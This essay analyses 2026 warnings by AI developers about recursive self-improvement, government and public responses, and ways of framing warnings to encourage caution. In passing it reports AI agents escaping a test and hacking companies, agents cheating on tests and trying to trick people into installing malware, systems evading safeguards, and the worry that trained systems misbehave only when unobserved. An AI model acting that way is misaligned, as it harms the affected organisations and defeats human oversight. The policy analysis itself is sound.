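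A government official may doubt some parts of a developer's warning more than others. A company can support claims about what its AI can do with figures and products that people can try, while its claims about losing control concern the future. An official could easily accept the first and dismiss the second as a bid for favourable rules. The developer's warning would then do more than an outsider's to attract governments to AI that speeds up its own development, without doing more to deter them from pursuing it.

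Critics were suspicious of the warning from the start. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think Anthropic's June warning was a genuine call to slow down, and that Dario Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, also quotes Giansiracusa as giving a slowdown "zero chance". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomed Amodei's point that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. But Karpf noted that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow, and argued that people should take his writing just seriously enough to stop trusting him with so much power.

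Whether a slowdown would favour the leading developer depends on how the slowdown is designed. A rule that lets every developer improve its models by the same amount each year preserves the lead, while a fixed limit on capability means the others can catch up. What the developers asked for therefore matters as well as who they were.

### What the developers asked for

In June, Anthropic made the modest request that the world have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI development. It expected to use that option itself if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Anthropic thought that a pause by one company would do little except change who was in the lead. A meaningful pause would need well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would need some way to check on the others. They would also have to agree on what starts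 the pause, what ends it and who decides.

Anthropic cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as a precedent, under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites. Anthropic conceded that such arrangements had taken decades to build, that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that whoever continued while others paused could inherit the lead. These are honest reasons why a pause is difficult, but they also show a government what it might gain by cheating.

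Within a week, Amodei had published a longer essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* whom two hobbits try to rouse in time to save his forest. He wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to also require tests for several dangers, including loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). But The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* points out that he also portrayed AI as a strategic weapon for states, so an official could find reasons in the same essay both to regulate AI and to race to develop it.

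On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and soon more than 1,200. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, among the signatories. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were not yet asking anyone to slow down.

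The signatories worked for competitors, which makes it harder to dismiss the letter as one company's attempt to hold back the rest, though the biggest companies could still have a shared interest. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, so the letter was partly a company position as well as a staff protest. Axios reports that one signatory, the OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned, as critics of the race do, that fear of falling behind could make governments tolerate catastrophic risks.

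By September, Amodei wanted to slow down, not just prepare to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which developers improve their models, because AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators almost the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably.

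The paper by Chan and colleagues followed on 28 September. It had more than 20 authors, including Pachocki, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. But they wrote in a personal capacity, as Stan (2026) notes in *The window for action may close*. Their requests to governments fell into three groups.

- They wanted officials to be able to see how far AI research has become automated, with auditors inside the companies and compulsory reports on the pace of progress.
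- They wanted ways to steer or stop an intelligence explosion, such as a speed limit on capabilities, an option to shut down dangerous experiments, and tools for verifying an international agreement.
- They wanted society to prepare for the effects, including emergency plans for cyberattacks, mass job losses and loss of control.

The AI pioneers and executives who warned of an intelligence explosion were more careful than some earlier writers about how likely one is. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that they called it far from certain but also warned that once an explosion began, "the window for action may close". That is a reason to act before the uncertainty is resolved.

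Chan and colleagues acknowledged a danger similar to the one critics of warnings describe. They wrote that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead into a decisive one, and that "even the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke international conflict". That prospect can provoke a government only if the government believes in it, and they wrote the paper to convince heads of government that it was real. They evidently thought the benefit of preparation outweighed this risk. To reduce the risk, they asked governments to clarify how deterrence would apply around an intelligence explosion, so that nobody escalates by mistake, and to seek agreements that let countries slow down without fear of falling behind.

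In November, Amodei (2026) turned his request into an outline for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The outline had five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. The wait would most constrain whichever company had the strongest model, often Anthropic, so the rule is not obviously designed to protect a leader.

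Amodei still opposed a general pause. He called it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. He also admitted a tension in Anthropic's strategy, which works best if the company is ahead, even though being ahead speeds up the field.

### "We can't pause"

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the clearest statement in favour of continuing the race on 8 September, when he said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". Two days earlier, Pachocki had written that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Also on 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving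 Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

Bessent's objection does not address what the developers asked for. The July signatories and Anthropic already agreed that stopping alone was too risky, and they wanted Washington to help create a way for countries to slow down together. Bessent treated China's refusal as fixed, while the developers saw it as a problem for diplomats and engineers to work on. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations made a case similar to Bessent's against the June proposal, under the heading "Why the AI race can't slow down".

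The developers' warnings may have strengthened this argument, though Vance had already used it in 2025. A Chinese lead in AI could make everything else irrelevant only if such a lead were decisive, and Anthropic and the September paper both gave reasons to think it might be. Amodei also wanted democracies to stay ahead. He disagreed with Bessent more about how much the leader could safely slow down than about whether the United States should lead.

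The administration was also open to some cooperation with China. In September the White House took steps to establish a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised. A hotline would not slow AI development, but pursuing one suggests that the administration cares about more than winning.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in early December that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, had attacked Amodei's motives by calling his November plan "regulatory capture". In practice this criticism favoured racing, because Sacks offered no other limit on speed, though opposing a rule because it benefits large companies is not itself a call to race. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, an article in the conservative National Review, that the proposals had met with a "chilly reception outside Anthropic".

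Amodei had expected the accusation, writing in his September essay that people had already accused Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture for supporting regulation. The best evidence for the accusation is a draft law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published in October. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), the draft would let the government act against advanced models only when they posed an imminent, catastrophic risk. It would also override some state laws, although Anthropic said this part was badly worded and promised to rewrite it.

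But safety advocates criticized the draft because they thought it was weaker than the main bill already before Congress, whereas Sacks thought Amodei wanted too much control. A proposal that looks too weak to one side and too strong to the other might well come from a company trying to design a law for its own benefit, or from one looking for a compromise that could pass. The draft shows that Anthropic had interests in the outcome, which nobody disputed, but it cannot show that the danger was invented.

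New York Assemblymember Alex Bores accused technology companies of a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. A legislator who sees this may reasonably discount OpenAI's next warning.

Politics also affected who got a hearing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes Amodei as a bogeyman for Trump's supporters. Altman, by contrast, said in July that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow AI as it became more powerful. The same warning may therefore help in Washington if it comes from Altman but hurt if it comes from Amodei.

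### Trump's changing tone

Trump's first response in September came on the 14th, a day or two after Amodei's essay appeared, when he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Two weeks later he hosted the heads of the leading companies at the White House to sign the accord on safety.

The accord was a one-page promise by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to adopt "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Vance used the occasion to promote working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The text left room for future laws. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while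 Sacks treated the matter as settled.

On the same day, Trump ordered the federal government to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official use. Bostrom had made "superintelligence" famous as the name of a danger, and Trump made it the official label for a technology he promised not to stifle. Trump could have picked up the word from companies, which had been using it to attract investors. Even so, this is one of the clearest cases in the dispute of a government adopting the vocabulary of a warning without its caution.

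On 4 October Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, the Washington Examiner reported. Putting an intelligence chief in charge could suit either a race with China or an effort to control a dangerous technology. In early November Trump told reporters, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November Bloomberg reported that he had told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

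By November Trump had moved from calling the danger a hoax to accepting that AI needed some management, but he did not accept any limit that might lose the United States its lead. In Karnofsky's terms, he had added a little of the caution frame, but the competition frame still dominated.

### The leaders' call for control

Other governments were more receptive. On 21 September leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published a joint statement. The next day, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number of countries at 21. The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa.

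*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) calls for companies to accept compulsory testing before release and independent evaluation. It calls for governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also calls for members of the United Nations to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

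The leaders' first reason for concern was that AI systems had evaded safeguards in tests and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Their second was that "leading scientists and executives" were warning that AI might develop faster than people could manage it. Their mention of executives suggests that it mattered to them who was giving the warning.

The leaders' wording also resembles that of the July letter. The employees had written that to realise AI's potential, "industry, government, and society at large may need the option to buy time". The leaders began a sentence with the same phrase about realising AI's potential, named industry, governments and society in the same order, and wrote that they "must act now". Both texts then call for people to address the risks and "strengthen oversight". Someone who worked on the leaders' statement had probably read the letter, or worked with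 people who had. This is better evidence of influence than anything connecting "Situational Awareness" to the US commission's proposal for an AGI project.

But the leaders dropped the idea of buying time and did not mention automated AI research. Testing a model before release would also do little to prevent an intelligence explosion, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute pressed this point in *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026). He called the statement an excellent first step but wanted countries to make companies limit recursive self-improvement immediately, as the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, had urged. He also warned governments not to shield the companies from legal liability in return for their cooperation.

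No leader of the United States, China, Britain or France was on the original list. Most of the countries that signed have little prospect of leading the AI race, so they would give up less by slowing it. Their caution may be sincere, but it does not show how a government with a leading developer of its own would respond. The leaders who signed did protect one interest by asking that stronger oversight not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits.

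In November another group of governments issued a declaration on AI safety and security, following a call made in Paris. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) opens with the governments' shared interest in AI that is safe and secure but also useful and widely available. It also describes AI as an unprecedented source of progress, so governments could support safety without giving up any of their hopes for the technology.

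### China's reading

The strongest official language about an intelligence explosion came from China. In November, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on practical problems in governing AI worldwide. It warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to a LessWrong post on Trump and superintelligence, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

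The essay is evidence against the simplest account of attention hazards, in which a rival government hears about an intelligence explosion and sees only an advantage to gain. It also makes Bessent's certainty about China harder to justify. But a theory journal does not set policy, and a government can fear a technology and still pursue it, as the American government was doing. The essay may also have had a diplomatic purpose, since a larger role in making international rules would give China more influence.

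Some Chinese readers were also sceptical of the developers' warnings. Two weeks after Anthropic's June warning, a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai pointed out how close the warning was to the company's stock market filing. The centre's paper, *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), also described Anthropic as calling on the main AI laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause, although Anthropic had asked only for the ability to do so. The suspicion about motives was the same as in America, and the exaggeration could have made the company look less sincere when it continued development.

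### Warnings, incidents and visible capabilities

Other events around the same time could also have influenced what governments did after the warnings. The Trump administration had become a gatekeeper for the industry after Anthropic's Mythos announcement in April, two months before the June warning. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The July letter appeared a week later. In early September OpenAI released a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, and announced that another model had solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

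The table gives the most likely main cause of each response, judging by its timing and by the reasons that officials gave.

| Response in 2026 | What came before it | Most likely main cause |
|---|---|---|
| The White House becomes a gatekeeper, from April | Anthropic reveals Mythos's hacking ability | A visible capability |
| US state lawmakers call for protection, 3 September | Reports of AI agents hacking companies | Incidents |
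| Bessent rejects a pause, 8 September | Warnings from staff at OpenAI and Anthropic | Existing rivalry with China |
| Leaders call for control, 21 September | Incidents, the July letter and Amodei's essay | Incidents and warnings together |
| White House accord, 29 September | A run of safety failures, and months of talks with companies | Incidents, with terms that suited the companies |
| Sacks alleges regulatory capture | Amodei's proposals | The proposals, and distrust of their author |
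| Qiushi essay, November | Incidents and warnings in the United States | Unclear |

Sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI wrote in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) that recent reports had made the question more urgent. They cited agents that cheated on tests, hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software, and called this a "warning shot". These lawmakers had already written safety laws and did not need an essay to persuade them, but the incidents gave them examples to show their colleagues.

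The same was true inside AI companies. Altman said the Hugging Face breach was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused some of its training because of it. For more than ten years he had known the arguments that AI could be dangerous, and they had led him to found OpenAI.

The September paper cannot have prompted the leaders' statement, which appeared a week before it, and is unlikely to have led to the accord that six companies signed the day after the paper appeared. Amodei's November proposals came too late to explain any of the changes in September and October. The June warning and the July letter had more time to influence governments, but only the letter visibly influenced a government text.

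Warnings and incidents partly overlap, because governments learned about several of the incidents from the developers. OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had hacked Hugging Face was a kind of warning, backed by evidence that nobody could dismiss as speculation, and an outside critic could not have given it. The developers' greatest advantage as messengers may therefore be that they can report what their systems have done, which does not depend on anyone trusting their forecasts or motives.

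Such a disclosure, like any demonstration, can also draw attention to what AI can do, for instance among military planners. So far, however, officials who cited the incidents have usually done so to argue for testing and oversight. No government is known to have started a new project to automate AI research because of the developers' warnings, although a secret project would be hard to detect. The purpose of Trump's task force could be interpreted either way.

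Without the warnings, governments would probably still have responded to the hacking with more testing and reporting. They would have been less likely to discuss the pace of AI development, because a break-in by itself is a reason to improve security, and its connection to automated research has to be explained. The developers explained that connection, but few governments had acted on their argument by December.

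### What the public thought

On 8 October AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, published a survey in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast. Majorities of both parties agreed. Only 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

The warnings may have contributed to this, but the poll is not evidence that they did. People had also heard about hacking by AI agents, and many were worried about jobs. A single survey cannot measure whether opinion had changed since June, and people can think AI is moving too fast without having heard of an intelligence explosion.

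The 8% figure makes it unlikely that talk of superintelligence had made the public enthusiastic about a race. But a survey of ordinary adults would miss the few readers with the money or power to start one. The cautious majority had not yet gotten a law. Six weeks after the poll, Trump was still telling foreign leaders that he opposed robust regulation, and Amodei's speed limits were only a proposal to Congress.

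## Can a warning be written so that it encourages caution?

Anyone who warns that AI might speed up its own development also has to say that AI could become very powerful, which is the part that attracts builders. But writers can choose what else to say, what to ask for and whom to tell. Most advice on these choices comes from people's own experience, and the available experiments test only a little of it.

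### Explain who would be harmed, and how

In the earlier example with two rivals, a warning slowed them down only if their concern about the danger outweighed the appeal of a bigger prize. On Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky recommends explaining one danger in particular, which is that misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) could end up in conflict with all humans, including the ones who built it. People have much less reason to hurry to build something that is likely to harm its owner.

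Karnofsky has mixed feelings about spreading two other messages by themselves. One is that powerful AI matters enormously and may arrive soon. The other is that AI could endanger the world, with little explanation of how. He thinks "dangerous" tends to imply "powerful and important", so a vague warning may excite the same people as a promise of powerful AI would.

A vague warning can also fail later. Karnofsky worries that developers will respond to alarming incidents by training their AI systems to behave better, and that people will conclude the problem is solved when incidents become rarer. But the training might have taught the systems to misbehave only when nobody can catch them. He compares this to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean because he was good at hiding his doping. A warning based only on the hacking incidents of 2026 would have this weakness, because developers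 might stop that behaviour without making their systems trustworthy.

But explaining all this takes time. Karnofsky wants people to understand the argument well enough to defend it in a detailed discussion, which is a lot to ask of a busy minister.

Daniel Kokotajlo gave a shorter version in his July interview with 80,000 Hours, according to the summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). He said that a country's own nuclear weapons are extremely unlikely to explode on it, whereas under current conditions AI is more likely than not to turn on its makers. He added that a president could not use nuclear weapons to become dictator of the United States, but might be able to use superintelligence to do so. Politicians who doubt that machines will rebel can still worry about a president seizing power this way. However, fear that somebody else would control AI helped persuade Elon Musk and Sam Altman to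 start OpenAI, so this argument could also encourage a race.

### Karnofsky's precautions

Karnofsky faced this problem when he wrote "The Most Important Century", a series of blog posts arguing that AI might transform the world within decades. He thought people needed to understand this possibility before they could do anything useful about it, but he was nervous about whom the posts would excite, so he took several precautions.

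- He chose a title about a century because he expected that time frame to be less exciting to the people who worried him most.
- He raised the danger of misaligned AI in two pieces, one of them by a guest, before discussing how soon powerful AI might arrive.
- He discussed at length the problem of caring too much about competition and too little about caution.
- He ended the series with a piece against being too quick to act.
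- He accepted invitations to appear on podcasts but did not seek them, expecting hosts who were already interested to treat the subject in more depth.

Karnofsky says he isn't sure he got all the trade-offs right. The order of the posts could help only people who read them in order, and by holding back on promotion he also lost readers who might have become more careful. These precautions also wouldn't help with a reader such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, who understood the danger but saw winning as the way to avoid it.

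### Question the value of winning

A writer who wants caution therefore has a reason to avoid vivid claims about decisive national advantage, such as Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War. The temptation to make such claims is strong. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer about an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." But officials who start paying attention because a warning mentions China are likely to judge every proposal by whether it helps to beat China.

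Karnofsky cites *Technology Roulette* and the CNAS piece *Killer Apps* as attempts to change that standard by separating superiority from security. Under this argument, officials can keep national security as their goal and only have to accept that a country could have the best AI in the world and still suffer a disaster caused by its own systems.

Another approach is to deny that anyone can win the race. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* argues that neither the United States nor China can achieve true dominance in technology. If officials believed this, they would have less reason to race. But writers who expect an intelligence explosion to give its owner enormous power can't honestly use this argument. It might also make AI sound too ordinary to need special precautions.

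Those writers can instead ask what the winner would do next. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, published in October 2025, quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern putting this question to people who want to beat China to AGI. In Gwern's scenario, America wins by a year and China starts a crash programme to catch up. America could sabotage Chinese computers, seek approval for air strikes, sell China the technology, or just enjoy a year of fast economic growth until China has AGI too. Even readers who don't believe that AI might escape control can see that none of these is obviously a victory.

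### Ask for something specific

If a warning offers no remedy, readers will supply their own, and the familiar remedy for a national security official is to get ahead of rivals. The biologists who warned about recombinant DNA in 1974 avoided this by naming the experiments they wanted to postpone. Karnofsky similarly recommends saying that AI developers should have to demonstrate that a system is safe before they deploy it, instead of deciding for themselves whether it is.

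A warning also has to request measures that address the danger, and a rule about deployment does not cover research inside a company. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo's suggestions for the near future include requiring developers to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and development. This would directly limit how fast a company could automate its own research. He also wants governments to track chips.

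The AI Futures Project tests requests like these by writing scenarios, a practice it calls scenario scrutiny. The writer describes step by step what would happen if a government adopted the policy, keeps asking "what happens next?", and checks whether anyone in the story is acting against their own interests for no reason. For example, the leading company in "AI 2027" must choose between running an AI it doesn't trust and losing its lead to China, and making developers legally liable for harm would not change that choice much.

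The group found a mistake in its plan this way. It wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause, then realised that neither could check on the other because much of the necessary technology did not exist. It revised an earlier part of the story to include a crash programme to develop that technology.

The group acknowledges that the method has weaknesses. Detail can make a story seem more likely than it is, and busy officials may prefer a page of principles. Also, a story in which a policy works shows only that success is imaginable.

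### The plan to delay superintelligence to 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published its own proposal as a scenario, *AI 2040*. *AI 2040* calls the proposal "Plan A" because it is a recommendation and not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it by ten years.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains how the delay would work.

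1. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down the existing ones. The authors estimate that they could find 98.5% of them.
2. The chips go into data centres that both countries can audit, so neither has to trust the other.
3. Developers keep improving AI under a shared limit on its abilities, which both countries raise together.
4. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI about as capable as the best human experts, and use it to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

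The developers would also have to publish their research. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that this would help outsiders notice unsafe training and help other companies catch up, so that no single company or country controlled the technology.

If a deal like this collapsed after several years, both countries would have far more chips than when it began, which could make a later race worse. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power would make AI research about three times as fast, so a hundredfold increase would make it roughly ten times as fast. The plan therefore gives both countries switches that can destroy the new data centres. As a cruder safeguard, America could build its data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the other side could easily seize them in a conflict.

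Plan A also lets countries become rich without winning a race, so its promise of wealth may be less likely to attract builders. Even with the delay, Plan A predicts that the economy would grow so quickly that governments would limit it to doubling once a year. Only 8% of Americans would still have paid jobs by 2036–37, but everyone would receive a share of the wealth.

The earlier two-rival example shows why sharing matters. With a prize of 100 and no perceived danger, each rival made an effort of 25, and the chance of disaster was 10%. If a deal guarantees each rival 40 whoever wins, only 20 is left to compete for. Each rival's effort then falls to 20/4 = 5, and the chance of disaster falls to 2%, although neither has become more afraid of AI. This works only if both believe the guarantee, which is why inspections are such a large part of the plan.

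### How people received it

Reactions to Plan A depended heavily on whether people expected superintelligence at all. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* collected dozens of them. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found the scenario so implausible that he did not know where to start. Nate Soares of MIRI called it the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen. He doubted it would work as written, but thought trying it might produce evidence that persuaded leaders to shut down AI development. The writer Ramez Naam accepted that the plan was meant to prevent authoritarianism but called its proposals profoundly authoritarian.

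Other critics focused on the politics. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objected that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* supported the openness about research but objected that the plan has no real procedure for making decisions once both countries can see each other's chips. These objections are serious because two governments could share every fact about a new model and still disagree about whether to allow it.

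The authors are not confident either. Rodriguez and Cox give their odds of something like Plan A happening as 5–20%, while Friedman gives 3–15% for individual authors. In August, after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, Kokotajlo put the chance at 18%, up from 15%. The authors also estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who helped improve the plan before publication, thought the group was inadvertently strengthening the harmful idea of a race with China by writing about it so much. Kokotajlo replied on the Lawfare podcast that people in Washington already thought this way, and that the group wanted to "meet them where they are" and then offer a way out. But he added that Ngo might be right. Mowshowitz also hates talk of a race, but expected most readers to dismiss the scenario as unrealistic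 if it left out the race.

Kokotajlo's defence is reasonable for Washington, where the idea of a race was common long before July 2026. It is weaker for readers elsewhere who had not thought of AI as a race, and a public website reaches them too. He also regretted that almost nothing important happens in the scenario until China agrees to a deal. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. This message would encourage caution better, because officials could act on it without waiting for China.

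It is too early to say whether the plan has influenced any government. Later in July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked for ways to slow development. Kokotajlo found this very encouraging but did not claim that the plan had prompted their request.

### Speak privately or publish?

Karnofsky prefers repeated conversations between people who know each other to what he calls "viral blasts". In a conversation, a speaker who notices that an official has heard only about the potential benefits can explain the risks, but an essay can't be adjusted once a stranger has misread it.

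Kokotajlo wrote on the AI Futures Project's blog that policy proposals should typically be published. Publication lets experts point out errors and lets people without access to officials join the argument. Private briefings can also promote a race, as Altman's did in 2017, and outsiders can't correct claims they don't hear. Writers can publish the full argument and then discuss it with officials, as Kokotajlo's group does.

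### Experiments and surveys

An experiment in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report on American public opinion, compared a message about winning with messages about danger. All participants first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. The researchers then randomly assigned some to read one of three short news articles, and asked whether America should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind.

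| Main message | Person quoted | Effect on support for military AI investment |
|---|---|---|
| America should invest heavily to stay ahead of China | A senior National Security Council official | Little change |
| An arms race could increase the risk of catastrophic war | Elon Musk | Agreement fell by 27% |
| An arms race could increase that risk, and AI should benefit all people | Stephen Hawking | Little change |

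This is some evidence that describing a danger can make people less keen to race. But only one of the two articles describing the same danger had a clear effect, and they differed in both the speaker and the appeal to common humanity, so it is unclear which difference mattered. The danger they described was war rather than AI escaping control. Even the comparison group had read about an arms race, so the experiment cannot show how people react when they first hear about one.

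The participants often saw no conflict between racing and cooperating. Of those who wanted America to cooperate with China, 29% also wanted more military AI. People who read the article quoting Musk were more likely to treat the two policies as alternatives. The researchers concluded that warnings about an arms race need to explain this trade-off, which fits Karnofsky's advice to explain the details.

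*US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* reports a randomised experiment in which Chinese internet users became more willing to share their data with private companies after researchers reminded them of competition with America in AI or of American sanctions. Talk of rivalry may therefore make people more willing to help their own country's technology firms, though sharing data is very different from funding a national AI project.

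In ordinary surveys, many people's support for leading the world in AI seems to depend on whether the question makes them weigh it against stricter rules. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of 2,000 Americans rated the importance of leading the world in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and that people more familiar with AI rated it higher. But when pollsters made voters choose, most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026).

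People who think AI is risky also tend to want more control over it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that they are more likely to support slowing AI down, and *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found across seven countries that they are more likely to support regulation. These correlations do not prove that a warning would change anyone's mind, because people who already distrust technology might both see more risk in AI and want more rules.

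All this evidence comes from the general public, so it cannot show how officials or investors would respond. Officials have duties, rivals and briefings that survey participants do not, and investors can make money from how they respond. Averages also hide the few readers who matter most. Suppose a warning moves 997 people 5 points towards caution on a 100-point scale, and moves three wealthy investors 80 points towards building. The average still moves 4.7 points towards caution, so the warning would appear successful in an experiment even if the three investors then founded a laboratory.

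### What the writer cannot control

Most people will hear about a warning secondhand. Mowshowitz expected that most people discussing Plan A would not read it, and would reduce it to about five points, beginning with the advice to slow AI down. Axios had already shortened it to "slow everything down". This leaves out the extraordinary growth that Plan A forecasts but keeps its request. Many people remembered "AI 2027" for its year. A recommendation may survive summarising better than a forecast's uncertainty does, though two examples are not much evidence.

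Details that are hard to explain are easily lost when a warning is retold. Suppose the claim that AI will be powerful survives each retelling 90% of the time, while the explanation of why it could harm its builders survives 50% of the time. After three retellings, the claim has about a 73% chance of remaining (0.9³) and the explanation about 13% (0.5³). These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it may help to put both ideas into one short sentence, such as "whoever builds this first may lose control of it", so that a summary that mentions AI's power is more likely to mention the danger too.

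Ngo suggested removing the dates from Plan A because he thought people would fixate on 2040. Mowshowitz replied that a story like this needs dates and that critics would have mocked the authors for leaving them out. Someone who sees only the title "AI 2040" might think its authors expect superintelligence in 2040, when they expect it about a decade earlier unless governments act.

Trying to control how people react can also make a warning less accurate. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his aim with Plan A was careful analysis, not persuasion, and that the group would probably annoy many people through "clumsy framing". He hoped that more skilful people would make it compelling. He told Axios that it was worth recommending what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen.

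The group did make some concessions to its audience. Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the plan, says the group moved a discussion of how to divide up galaxies out of the main text because it feared putting off policymakers in Washington. Colleagues also warned him not to call the payments to citizens a universal basic income. Neither choice hid what the group believed, since the epilogue and a supplement still discuss the galaxies.

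If a writer thought superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage but told officials that it would not, officials who found out would have good reason to doubt the rest of the warning, including the part about danger. Leaving the advantage out is less dishonest, but it can still look like manipulation if officials learn that the writer did it to influence them. Karnofsky reduced that risk by listing his precautions in a footnote, where the people he had hoped not to excite could also read them.
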